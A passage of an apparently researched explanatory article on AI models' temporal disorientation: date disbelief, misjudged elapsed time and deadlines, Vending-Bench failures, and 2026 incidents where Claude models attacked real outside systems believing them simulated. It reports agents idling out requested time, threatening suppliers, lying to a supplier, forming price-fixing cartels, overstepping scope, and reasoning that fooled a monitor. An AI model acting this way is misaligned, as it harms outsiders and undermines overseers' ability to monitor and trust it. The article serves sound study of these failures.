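Next the team looked for the particular examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, either Gemini's response or the OLMo one mentioned a date. The team treated these prompts differently from the other 9,266:

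| The 734 date-related prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date disbelief after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | OLMo responses | Yes |
| Left out | OLMo responses | No |
| OLMo responses | Gemini's responses | No |
| Left out | Gemini's responses | Yes, almost as before |

About 7% of the examples were enough to pass on the habit. Yet deleting the same 7% from Gemini's data barely reduced it.

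Google DeepMind calls the date-related prompts both sufficient and necessary, but "necessary" is a little misleading because the habit of doubting the date survives without them. The last two rows differ only in whether the training data includes OLMo responses on the 734 prompts, so adding these good examples removed the habit. Taking out Gemini's examples alone did almost nothing. With no examples about dates, the model followed the rest of its training, doubting the date if the rest came from Gemini and accepting it if the rest came from OLMo.

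It is harder to say why the rest of Gemini's data would also pass on a doubt about dates. The team suggests that the habit comes most strongly from the date-related prompts but also fits the general character conveyed by Gemini's other responses, so a model that learns the character picks up the habit too. This resembles the persona selection idea that Anthropic applied to Claudius's blazer. A more mundane possibility is that milder versions of the doubt got past the filter and the model generalized from them. The team says it can't tell which explanation is right.

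It does have evidence against two other explanations. The first is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data. This happens when the two models share the same starting weights, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not. The second is a single underlying "Gemini-ness" that brings every habit with it. This also looks unlikely, because the three habits responded differently. The tendency to express distress after repeated criticism, for example, hardly depended on which model had written the responses.

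The team also tried four other groups of prompts, and none changed date disbelief more than a random swap of the same size would have. One group contained 2,327 prompts where a response mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. That group's lack of effect is mild evidence that, at least in training, Gemini's doubts about the date do not simply follow from a habit of suspecting simulations. The evidence is only mild because the grading model flagged nearly a quarter of ordinary prompts, so it probably counted some very loose mentions.

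These results are preliminary and come from an informal research update. They cover one student model and one collection of prompts, and the team has not yet repeated the swap on Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts. The measure also counts a passing doubt in the reasoning the same as a refusal to summarize the document, so the score includes both Kaufman's harmless cases and Karpathy's stubborn one.

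The habit may not be limited to Google's models. A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick comparison and reported, without giving numbers, that two of Google's open Gemma models showed date disbelief, but not much more of it than Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### What a date line and a search tool can fix

Models can give the correct date when the system prompt states it, at least if they have learned to use that information. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model with a system prompt that gave the year, then tested it with 351 different years as the current year. Asked directly, it gave the right year 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a version without that training. Larger models were not always more accurate. Google's Gemma 3 gave the right year 98.6% of the time in its 12-billion-parameter version but only 29.6% in its 27-billion-parameter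 version.

In the verb-tense test, the year implied by the small OLMo 2 model's verbs matched the year in its prompt only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. The best result from any model was 53.3%. So a model can state the year it has been told and still write as if it were in another. Most of the target years were unrealistic, however. An actual agent has to move forward by a year or two, and nobody has shown that leftover habits of tense affect its decisions. Still, Gemini stated the date correctly for Kaufman and then described that year's events as projections, which is roughly what one would expect if the date a model states and the present its verbs imply were separate.

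The date in a prompt also has small effects on work that has nothing to do with dates. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six models on four standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and coding, changing only the date in the prompt. Between two plausible dates, a median of 6.6% of the test items switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The changes mostly canceled out, so overall accuracy moved by only about two percentage points. This is no reason to leave the date out, but a developer who adds a date line and sees one task start to fail should not assume that the model is treating the date as wrong.

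A date line does little to convince a model that suspects the scene is staged, because a staged scene would include one. Search results are better evidence because the model retrieves them itself, and a user who can fake a headline can't easily fake search results to match. Search worked for Karpathy, possibly because he had already given Gemini specific headlines, which the search then confirmed one by one. In Kaufman's examples, though, Gemini had search results and decided that those were simulated too, and a model that is suspicious enough can doubt every tool result in the same way.

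Developers could also change the model's starting belief about the date. One reader of Kaufman's post suggested training models on a description of what it is like to be an AI model, which would explain that their knowledge will be months out of date and that search results will look surprising. This would have a large effect in the Bayes example. After one page of news, a model that assigns a 10% chance to staging would be 83% sure that it is 2026 if it started at 50%, but only 9% sure if it started at 1%. The notice about recent events in Claude Opus 5's system prompt may help in a similar way, because fewer recent events will be unfamiliar to the model. Google DeepMind's results point to a third method, which is to include a few hundred training examples in which a model reads a document from after its cutoff and carries on with the task.

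### Models released in late 2026

Some recent models can reason correctly about their own age. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, tested what current Claude and OpenAI models, including Claude Fable 5.2, knew about themselves. Without a system prompt, they knew which family they belonged to but not which version they were. They learned little more when given free access to the web and coding tools, and most of what they did learn came from finding their knowledge cutoff and concluding that they must be a model released after it. Gemini did not make this inference when it mistook its cutoff for the present.

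Variengien did not test date disbelief, which would have meant telling the models the date and seeing whether they disputed it. A model can also reason well about release dates when asked but forget to do so in the middle of another task. There appears to be no published test of date disbelief in the models released this autumn. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most recent model with firm evidence of date disbelief. In Google DeepMind's tests, it doubted the date more often than the models it taught.

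Later cutoffs should make the problem smaller for a while. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has a March 2026 cutoff, so it is missing less recent history, at least in the domains where its knowledge actually extends that far. Running Google DeepMind's 800 prompts on the new models would test this directly, and a reader has asked the team to publish the prompts. The test would be worth repeating with newer documents as each model gets older, because a model that accepts December 2026 as the date may still reject December 2027.

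## Misjudging how much time has passed

A model that uses December 5, 2026, as today's date may still be unable to tell whether it started work ten minutes or three hours ago, because it reads tokens and has no clock of its own. Two neighboring tokens may be milliseconds apart, or an hour apart if a slow tool ran between them.

An agent with two timestamps can subtract one from the other to find how much time has passed. Without them, it has to rely on rougher clues, such as the dates on files it has created, test output showing a run time of 2.34 seconds, or the number of steps in its history.

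Suppose a user asks an agent at 2:00 to spend an hour cleaning up a customer database. The agent may first have to forecast how long the job will take. It then has to keep working until 3:00, and at 2:50 it may have to decide whether the list of new orders it fetched at 2:05 is still current. Afterwards, the user may ask how long it spent. Researchers have tested each of these abilities, and an agent can be good at one and poor at another.

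### Working for a requested time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents can work for as long as a user asks. Its 222 tasks came from 18 existing benchmarks and ranged from multiple-choice science questions to programming projects that take hours. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, and the prompt ended with a request to work for a set time, such as a full 5 minutes or a full 2 hours. Requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours, and the longest request for a task was usually 16 times the shortest. The agents could check the time whenever they liked, but a separate timer they couldn't access measured the runs.

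The main measure is the typical factor by which an agent missed the request. If $R_i$ is the requested time in run $i$ and $T_i$ is the actual time, the typical miss over $n$ runs is

$$D = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\ln\frac{T_i}{R_i}\right|\right)$$

Taking twice as long as requested and taking half as long both count as a miss of 2, and a perfect score is 1.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical miss | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
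|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times |

If a user asks for 60 minutes, an agent with a 2.86-fold miss stops after about 21 or 172 minutes. Astra, with its typical miss, would stop after 51 or 71 minutes.

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how much time the user had asked it to spend. It ran over on 79% of requests for the shortest times and stopped early on 89% of requests for the longest. It did work longer when asked to on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimization problem, it worked for under 4 minutes when asked for 10, for 12 when asked for 40, and for about an hour when asked for 150.

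The scaffold explains little of this. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on a smaller set of tasks. Fable was on time in only 1 of 98 runs, and Astra still followed the requests much more closely than Fable did in either scaffold.

Most of these misses can be explained without a false belief. An agent that stops after 12 minutes because it considers the work finished may know that the user asked for 40. But one of Fable's runs does look like a mistake about time. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before checking the clock to "pace this against the 1.25-minute window", and it answered 15 minutes into the run. Fable often worked this way, thinking first and then counting from its first look at the clock. It could have avoided the error by checking the clock at the start, but by the time it did check,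 it could not work out from the current time alone when it had begun.

### Finishing on time by sleeping

Astra's punctuality is less impressive given how it used the time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify from timestamped transcripts, it appeared to finish and then deliberately paused itself until the time was up. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Sol also paused itself in 3 of the 13 on-time runs they reviewed on tasks that involved tools. Fable had only four such runs and was still working near the end of all of them, but on one science question it had an answer after about 20 seconds and then kept checking the clock until the 75 seconds had passed.

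An agent needs a fairly accurate sense of a deadline to sleep until it, so an agent that does this has largely kept track of time but doesn't use what remains for the task. Sleeping may do little harm, because extra time usually didn't help. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, the score was the same for the longest requested time as for the shortest, and it rose on only about a quarter. But a user who asked for an hour of work and got 20 minutes followed by a 40-minute pause would want to know, and *AgentTime* doesn't establish how often agents tell the user.

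The results are also limited because the three agents come from only two companies, all received the same wording of the instruction, and each tried each request only once. Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, so the study provides little evidence about runs that last for days.

### Forecasting how long a task will take

In a separate session, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents how long each task would take, then let them do it without requesting any particular duration. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median actual time was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Depending on the agent, between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were too long, whereas people usually underestimate how long their own work will take. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, although it was very good at stopping at a time someone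 else had set.

Earlier models made the same kind of error on much shorter tasks. Garikaparthi asked GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models to predict how long they would take on 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or a summary. The median GPT-5 prediction was 6.1 times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. The small models tended to guess too short, and their guesses were not significantly related to the actual times. Garikaparthi suggests that models learn from human writing how long a task takes a person, and so predict tens of seconds or minutes for work they finish in a few seconds.

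That can't be the whole explanation for newer models, which predict that they will be faster than people. In an earlier part of the *AgentTime* project, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 how long a skilled human professional would take, and its answers were about four times its estimates for itself. Perhaps the models have learned that they are faster than people, but not how much faster.

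Forecasts can also look well calibrated by luck. Two older agents, running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, predicted roughly an hour and a half for most programming tasks, and their forecasts hardly varied with the length of the task. Opus's average forecast of 99 minutes was close to the actual average of 85 only because its typical run happened to take about that long. GPT-5.5 forecast an average of 72 minutes, but its runs took an average of 17.5.

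Garikaparthi also asked four models which of two tasks would take them longer. On 11 pairs in which the harder-looking task was actually quicker, GPT-5 picked correctly only twice. This only suggests that GPT-5 was judging duration by apparent difficulty. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time for a single model, but if all four models guessed, at least one would do that badly about one time in eight.

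### Remembering how long a task took

The earlier models were no better at estimating how long a task took after doing it than before. When Garikaparthi asked for an estimate right after a response, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. After longer jobs with tools, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes.

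The newer agents did much better, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran an experiment to find out why. They took each agent's finished runs on 23 tasks and asked twice, in each of five conditions, how many minutes the run had taken:

| What the agent had when asked | Result |
|---|---|
| The finished session, its usual tools and an elapsed-time tool | Almost exact |
| The finished session and its usual tools | Usually close |
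| The finished session and no tools | Little change |
| A rebuilt transcript and no tools | Little change |
| A rebuilt transcript without timestamps or other time cues | Much worse |

In the last condition, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38. Astra's grew about 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold, both to a factor of about 2.6. So an agent that accurately reports how long it worked is mostly relying on timestamps in its own history. This method works well, but it fails if compaction or trimming removes the timestamps.

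Even without the cues, the agents still had some evidence of how much time had passed. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions, and without those the typical miss was 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. The amount of visible work a long task leaves behind is a reasonable guide to the time. In an earlier study of 200 runs in Claude Code, the number of visible events in the history correlated with running time at 0.91, slightly better than the agents' own estimates at 0.86.

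The last condition also removed the agents' hidden reasoning. On a science question, the agent does almost nothing but think, so removing its reasoning hides how much work it did as well as when. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the damage came from losing timestamps alone.

The agents also differed in how readily they gave an estimate. In 29 of 46 cases without time cues, Astra first replied without a number, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had to ask again for a best estimate. Fable did this 8 times. Sol always gave a number the first time, and its numbers were the furthest off. Saying it can't tell leaves the user uninformed, but an agent that guesses confidently may go on to plan around its guess.

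Astra's recall was good and GPT-5's was poor, but this doesn't show that models have developed a sense of time, because GPT-5 had no timestamps to read. Without timestamps, the 2026 agents' estimates were off by factors of 2.6 to 5.4, while GPT-5's estimates in the earlier study were about 1.7 times too long. The tasks were too different to show that models got worse, but these results give no clear sign that they got better at judging duration without cues.

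### Deciding when old information has expired

An agent can also go wrong by treating something it looked up earlier as still true. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called TicToc, with 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from stock trading, where facts change in seconds, to archives, where they hardly change. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from something it looked up earlier. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before that question, and at least five people judged whether the agent should look the answer up again. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which people clearly agreed.

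The score averages an agent's success on the two kinds of case:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(P(\text{looks it up} \mid \text{people would}) + P(\text{answers directly} \mid \text{people would})\Big)$$

An agent that either always or never looks things up scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, as expected, since it had no way to distinguish a short gap from a long one. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

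Most models did react to the timestamps, but by looking things up more often in general, even when people would not have. They also looked things up more in longer conversations. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models use the number of turns to judge how much time has passed, which would work badly for an agent that does fifty quick steps in a minute and then waits overnight for a reply.

The models' reasoning traces suggest that they misjudged the time because they rarely referred to the timestamps in their context window. Fewer than 4% of the traces from the Qwen3 models contained a timestamp. By the definition used here, an agent is disoriented if it quotes yesterday's stock price as the current price when both times are in its context window.

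Telling the models to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Longer instructions with worked examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a good deal, but not most of the other models. Training worked better. After Cheng and colleagues trained several small open models on some of the settings, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the models improved greatly on settings left out of the training.

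Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, also got good results from training. They taught a small model to choose the right action given a task description and the elapsed time, such as whether to refresh stored data that expires after ten minutes. With the time written in the prompt, the trained model was right 98.9% of the time. Feeding the time directly into the model's internal activations gave 93%. When they shuffled the times in that version, accuracy fell to 33%, so the model was clearly relying on the time it was given, whether or not it was correct. For simple expiry rules like this, they recommend ordinary code instead of a model.

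TicToc (2025) uses human preferences as its correct answers. Someone who rechecks a train time after ten minutes isn't really mistaken about time, even if most people wouldn't bother. Still, differences in preference can't easily explain the low scores, because Cheng and colleagues had already removed the cases on which people were unsure.

### Knowing the deadline and missing it

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer, one as the employer and one as the candidate, with four to six minutes to agree. The simulation deducted speaking time from the clock at a rate of 150 words per minute, and both copies were told this rule.

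When GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model then used in ChatGPT, was told the total time only at the start, it and its negotiating partner reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%). When every message included the number of seconds remaining, they reached a deal in 97 of 300 (32%). The offers were about as good in both conditions, but the agents with a countdown were more willing to accept them.

The model could negotiate under a limit on messages instead of seconds, and the pair then made a deal at least 98% of the time. Messages are easy for a model to count. In principle it could also have worked out the seconds, since an average negotiation of 627 words came to about 250 seconds at the stated speed, but it would have had to do the arithmetic.

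Not knowing the time may not fully explain why the agents failed. In another condition, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency. The reminder didn't include how much time was left, yet it led to more deals than the countdown did. At least part of the problem was that the model didn't respond to time pressure by accepting a deal.

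In May 2026 they also tried telling agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each move. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Total time stated once | Told to track the time itself | Countdown on every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

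Tracking time itself helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than a countdown did, helped GPT-4.1 somewhat, and made no difference for GPT-5-mini, so it is hard to recommend one fix for every agent. A developer who adds a clock should check that it changes the agent's behavior.

The countdown produced a statistically reliable improvement in only half of the ten model configurations. Some configurations, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, made almost no deals in any condition, so their results are little evidence of how well they track time. The test had no human participants, and people might also do poorly if they heard the deadline only once.

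### The delivery that had not arrived yet

The best-documented case of a small mistake about time growing into a larger problem comes from Vending-Bench, the simulated business on which Andon Labs later based Claudius's shop. In the original test, from February 2025, Backlund and Petersson gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, set prices, and tell a second AI agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. Each tool call moved the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning. They ran each model five times, and a typical run took 5 to 10 real hours. One person also did the task for five hours.

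Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, well above the human's $844. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that failed, usually in the same way. After ordering, the agent got an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the helper to stock them. The delivery often came later in the day, so the helper reported that the items weren't there. The agents tended to treat this error as a sign that something had gone badly wrong, whereas a person would probably have tried again in the afternoon or waited for the email that the simulation sent on delivery.

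The first mistake is small and understandable, because the email did give that date. The damage comes from what the agent concludes next. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the system had failed and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, the agent concluded that someone was stealing from the closed business and reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and became convinced that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. Its most drastic email gave the supplier one second to pay a refund. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.

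These agents could have found their mistake by checking the storage again, without remembering anything from weeks before. But an agent that believes someone has stolen from it has little reason to check.

One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. At message 245 it declared that its business had failed and that it could not continue. The scaffold kept prompting it to carry on, and it eventually wrote messages begging for something to do and questioning whether it was just a collection of algorithms. Around message 1,000, it began writing about itself in the third person, as a weary agent glancing at its inbox. At message 1,081 it reread an email and this time noticed that the date was after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It worked out that the goods had been delivered after all, asked the helper to restock, and made some sales.

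The correction had been available for a long time, but the agent made it only when it put two events in the right order, with the failed attempt first and the delivery second. It is hard to say whether the story format helped or the agent just happened to be writing that way when it noticed.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

One possible explanation is context rot, brought on by full context windows. Backlund and Petersson tested this by comparing, for each of nine models, the average day the agent stopped selling with the average day its 30,000-token memory filled up. The correlation was only 0.167. In seven of the models, sales stopped after the memory was full, when the context was no longer growing. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was 51 days. They concluded that a growing context could not be the only cause.

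This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only nine averages, and one of them, for Gemini 2.0 Pro, is far from the rest. That model's memory took 111 days to fill, about twice as long as any other model's, but it stopped selling on day 25. Its average and worst results are identical, which suggests its figures come from a single run. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation rises to about 0.81.

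A correlation of 0.81 wouldn't show that full memory causes failure, either. Both averages are in simulated days, so a model that sends fewer messages per day will tend to reach both points later. The scaffold starts to drop old messages when the memory is full. If agents failed because they had forgotten their orders, we would expect sales to stop some time after that, as they did in most cases.

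A direct experiment is better evidence against forgetting as the main cause. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. If dropped messages had been the main problem, more memory should have helped. But they tested one small model with only a few runs per setting, and results varied widely between runs. Even the largest setting was far below the million tokens that some current models can read, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents with very long contexts.

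Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without any sales, so the length of the run isn't a sufficient explanation either. A long run gives an agent more deliveries to misjudge and more time to build on a mistake, but the agent can make that mistake with its first order.

### Newer long-run tests

Andon Labs has since made the task harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a simulated year and adds delayed deliveries and suppliers who try to exploit the agent. Expected delivery dates are therefore even less reliable, and an agent that treats them as facts should do worse. The test is still unusually long, with 2,000 turns compared with at most 175 for the other benchmarks on a slide Petersson showed at a 2026 conference (AI Engineer, 2026).

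Andon Labs now reports a different kind of problem. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the agent falsely telling a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In other business simulations, the agent formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. An agent has to understand its situation fairly well to do either, which is some reason to think newer models keep better track of their business. But we can't tell from this how often they still try to stock goods that haven't arrived. Vending-Bench 2's headline score is an average over five runs, so we can't use it to distinguish a confused agent from one that negotiates badly.

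Another test from October 2026, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), makes delivery times hard to misjudge. Agents run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Orders take three days and arrive before the agent's day begins, and a daily report shows how much stock is still on the way. Even so, four of the five agents earned less than a simple set of ordering rules. They had trouble working out which actions were possible, managing the stock they had committed to, and changing their policies in response to results. The agents included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so current models still have these problems.

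Delayed information is a problem in several other simulated businesses:

- *MerchantBench* had eight models run an online store for a simulated year, in 48 runs. The best setup reached 27.3% of the average final assets of human participants. Some agents gradually stopped acting, as many did in the first Vending-Bench, and some failed to respond to refunds and bad reviews that came in long after the sale. Others reinforced wrong assumptions by saving them in memory.
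- *RetailBench* (2026) tested agents on a supermarket with late deliveries and aging stock. One of its three recurring failures was that agents didn't gather enough evidence before deciding, which was also what went wrong when Haiku checked its storage only once.
- *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) used six simulated wholesalers of perishable goods. It separates writing down the right diagnosis from consistently acting on it, because agents could do the first without the second. Training on saved moments from earlier runs made an agent keep its commitments to customers more reliably, although the effect on profit remained uncertain.

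These results suggest that current agents still handle delays poorly, but none of them measures the specific error from 2025. Researchers could measure it by running current models in the original Vending-Bench, with some deliveries arriving in the afternoon. They could count how often an agent tries to stock the machine too early, and how often it then waits or checks again instead of deciding that someone has cheated it. A model could easily try to stock the machine too early as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did but almost never decide that it had been cheated.

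## Mistaking the real for the simulated, and the simulated for the real

The Vending-Bench agent that reported a $2 fee to the FBI had treated a simulation as the real world. It did no harm, because nobody received the report. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an agent that treats the real world as a simulation may do things to real people that it would otherwise avoid.

| | Agent takes its surroundings to be real | Agent takes them to be simulated |
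|---|---|---|
| They are real | No error | Outsiders suffer from actions the agent considers harmless |
| They are simulated | The agent wastes effort or gives up a task it was free to do | No error, but testers learn less about how it acts in real use |

An agent's surroundings can also be partly real and partly simulated. Claudius had real customers, but the wholesalers it wrote to were Andon Labs staff. An agent can therefore be right about most of its surroundings but mistaken about an important part.

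### Simulation awareness and evaluation awareness

Simulation awareness means a model's statements that its surroundings are simulated. The name is a little misleading, because researchers count these statements even when they are false. Evaluation awareness means either a model's statements that it is being tested or its ability to tell tests from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) call the statements "unprompted" awareness. They call the ability "prompted" awareness, because they measure it by asking the model. AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

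An agent can recognise that it is being tested without believing that its surroundings are simulated, just as a learner driver takes a driving test on real roads. In one of the incidents below, Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was doing a security exercise and that the website it was attacking belonged to a real company. Claude Mythos 5 came close to the reverse in the experiments reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It knew that it was doing a hacking exercise and often discussed whether the internet services around it were simulated, but in only 2% of transcripts did it suspect a test of its alignment, meaning whether it would behave as its makers intend.

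During a test, a model may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks nothing is real, or better if it thinks its conduct is being examined, so the difference matters when interpreting the results.

### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of outside organizations. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in its alignment assessment that September. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic also had not told them which systems they were allowed to attack.

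| Model | What it took the outside systems to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Other contestants' targets in a sealed copy of the internet | Broke into one outside system, then recognized a real company and stopped |
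| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Attacked the company in four separate runs and took user data |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Broke into an outsider's machine after trying and failing to abandon the task |

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as serious.

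Early on, Mythos 5 ran into a public site's defenses against automated sign-ups and remarked that this "smells like the REAL internet." In its next step, it reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be an unacceptable attack on the outside world. It then decided that the internet was probably simulated, because it didn't recognize the organizations vouching for the sites' security certificates and because the date was in 2026. The certificates were genuine. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

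Anthropic showed each tool result from this run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the results as real in about 1% of its steps, described them as part of the simulation in 72%, and didn't address the question in 27%.

This comparison somewhat overstates the bias. The original model had been told there was no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. The fresh copies had not been told this, and they were answering a direct question while the original model was working on a task.

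Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action, even though evidence that the internet was real kept accumulating. It was close to zero when Mythos 5 published the package, around action 1,400.

Compaction also changed the answers abruptly. Acknowledgment fell to almost zero after the first summary and jumped back to about 40% after the second. The agent's beliefs about its surroundings on a given day probably depended in part on what a summary had happened to keep.

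The internal research model reached the public internet while looking for its target machine, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. It investigated much more carefully, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether what it had found was real. Some certificates matched the genuine ones exactly, but one reply seemed too fast for a real connection, and a well-known public file store was missing. The model decided that it was in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" of the world. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the same evidence pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. The model concluded again that it was in a replica in 75% of replays, so bad luck doesn't explain the mistake.

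This model stopped when it recognized a real company's name. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly believed that the exercise covered it. When asked at various points, it said the company was real and operating 89% of the time, and that it was authorized to access the company's system 75% of the time. It had found a company with almost the same name as its fictional target, could reach it from the exercise network, and assumed that the organizers had arranged this. In replays, adding a record that showed the business was years old made no difference, because the model's mistake was about the scope of the exercise. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which it accessed the company's system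 from about 69% to 23%, and almost all of the remaining activity was reading.

### Why Anthropic called the behavior misaligned

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models something false and they had, "arguably reasonably", believed it. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

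The September assessment identifies two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no sign that the model had a goal beyond the exercise.

The charge of recklessness is based largely on an experiment in which Anthropic edited the evidence that Mythos 5 saw just before it committed to its plan. Signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an unmistakable notice that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route in every replay. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead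 in 22% of replays.

It is therefore doubtful that Mythos 5 was simply disoriented. A disoriented agent acts on a false belief, but Mythos 5 did mostly the same things whether it called the internet real or simulated. The internal research model fits this definition better. It stopped in every replay when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and in none when the statement was that the environment was simulated.

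Mythos 5 may have persisted partly because the run was long. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also saw it in the other two incidents it studied closely.

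Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 recognized its environment as real even while calling it simulated, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 19% of the steps in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can make things up.

Training may also have contributed. Many of Anthropic's training tasks are simulated, which could lead a model to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behavior because a website was fake, and the website was in fact fake. Anthropic had also left out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when a task can't be done properly. A version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point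 scale of biased reasoning, while the released model averaged 4.1.

The false claim about the surroundings also misled software meant to catch bad behavior. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

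### The UK Institute's experiments

The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident with Mythos 5, in July 2026. The model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this time nobody had told it that the connection didn't exist.

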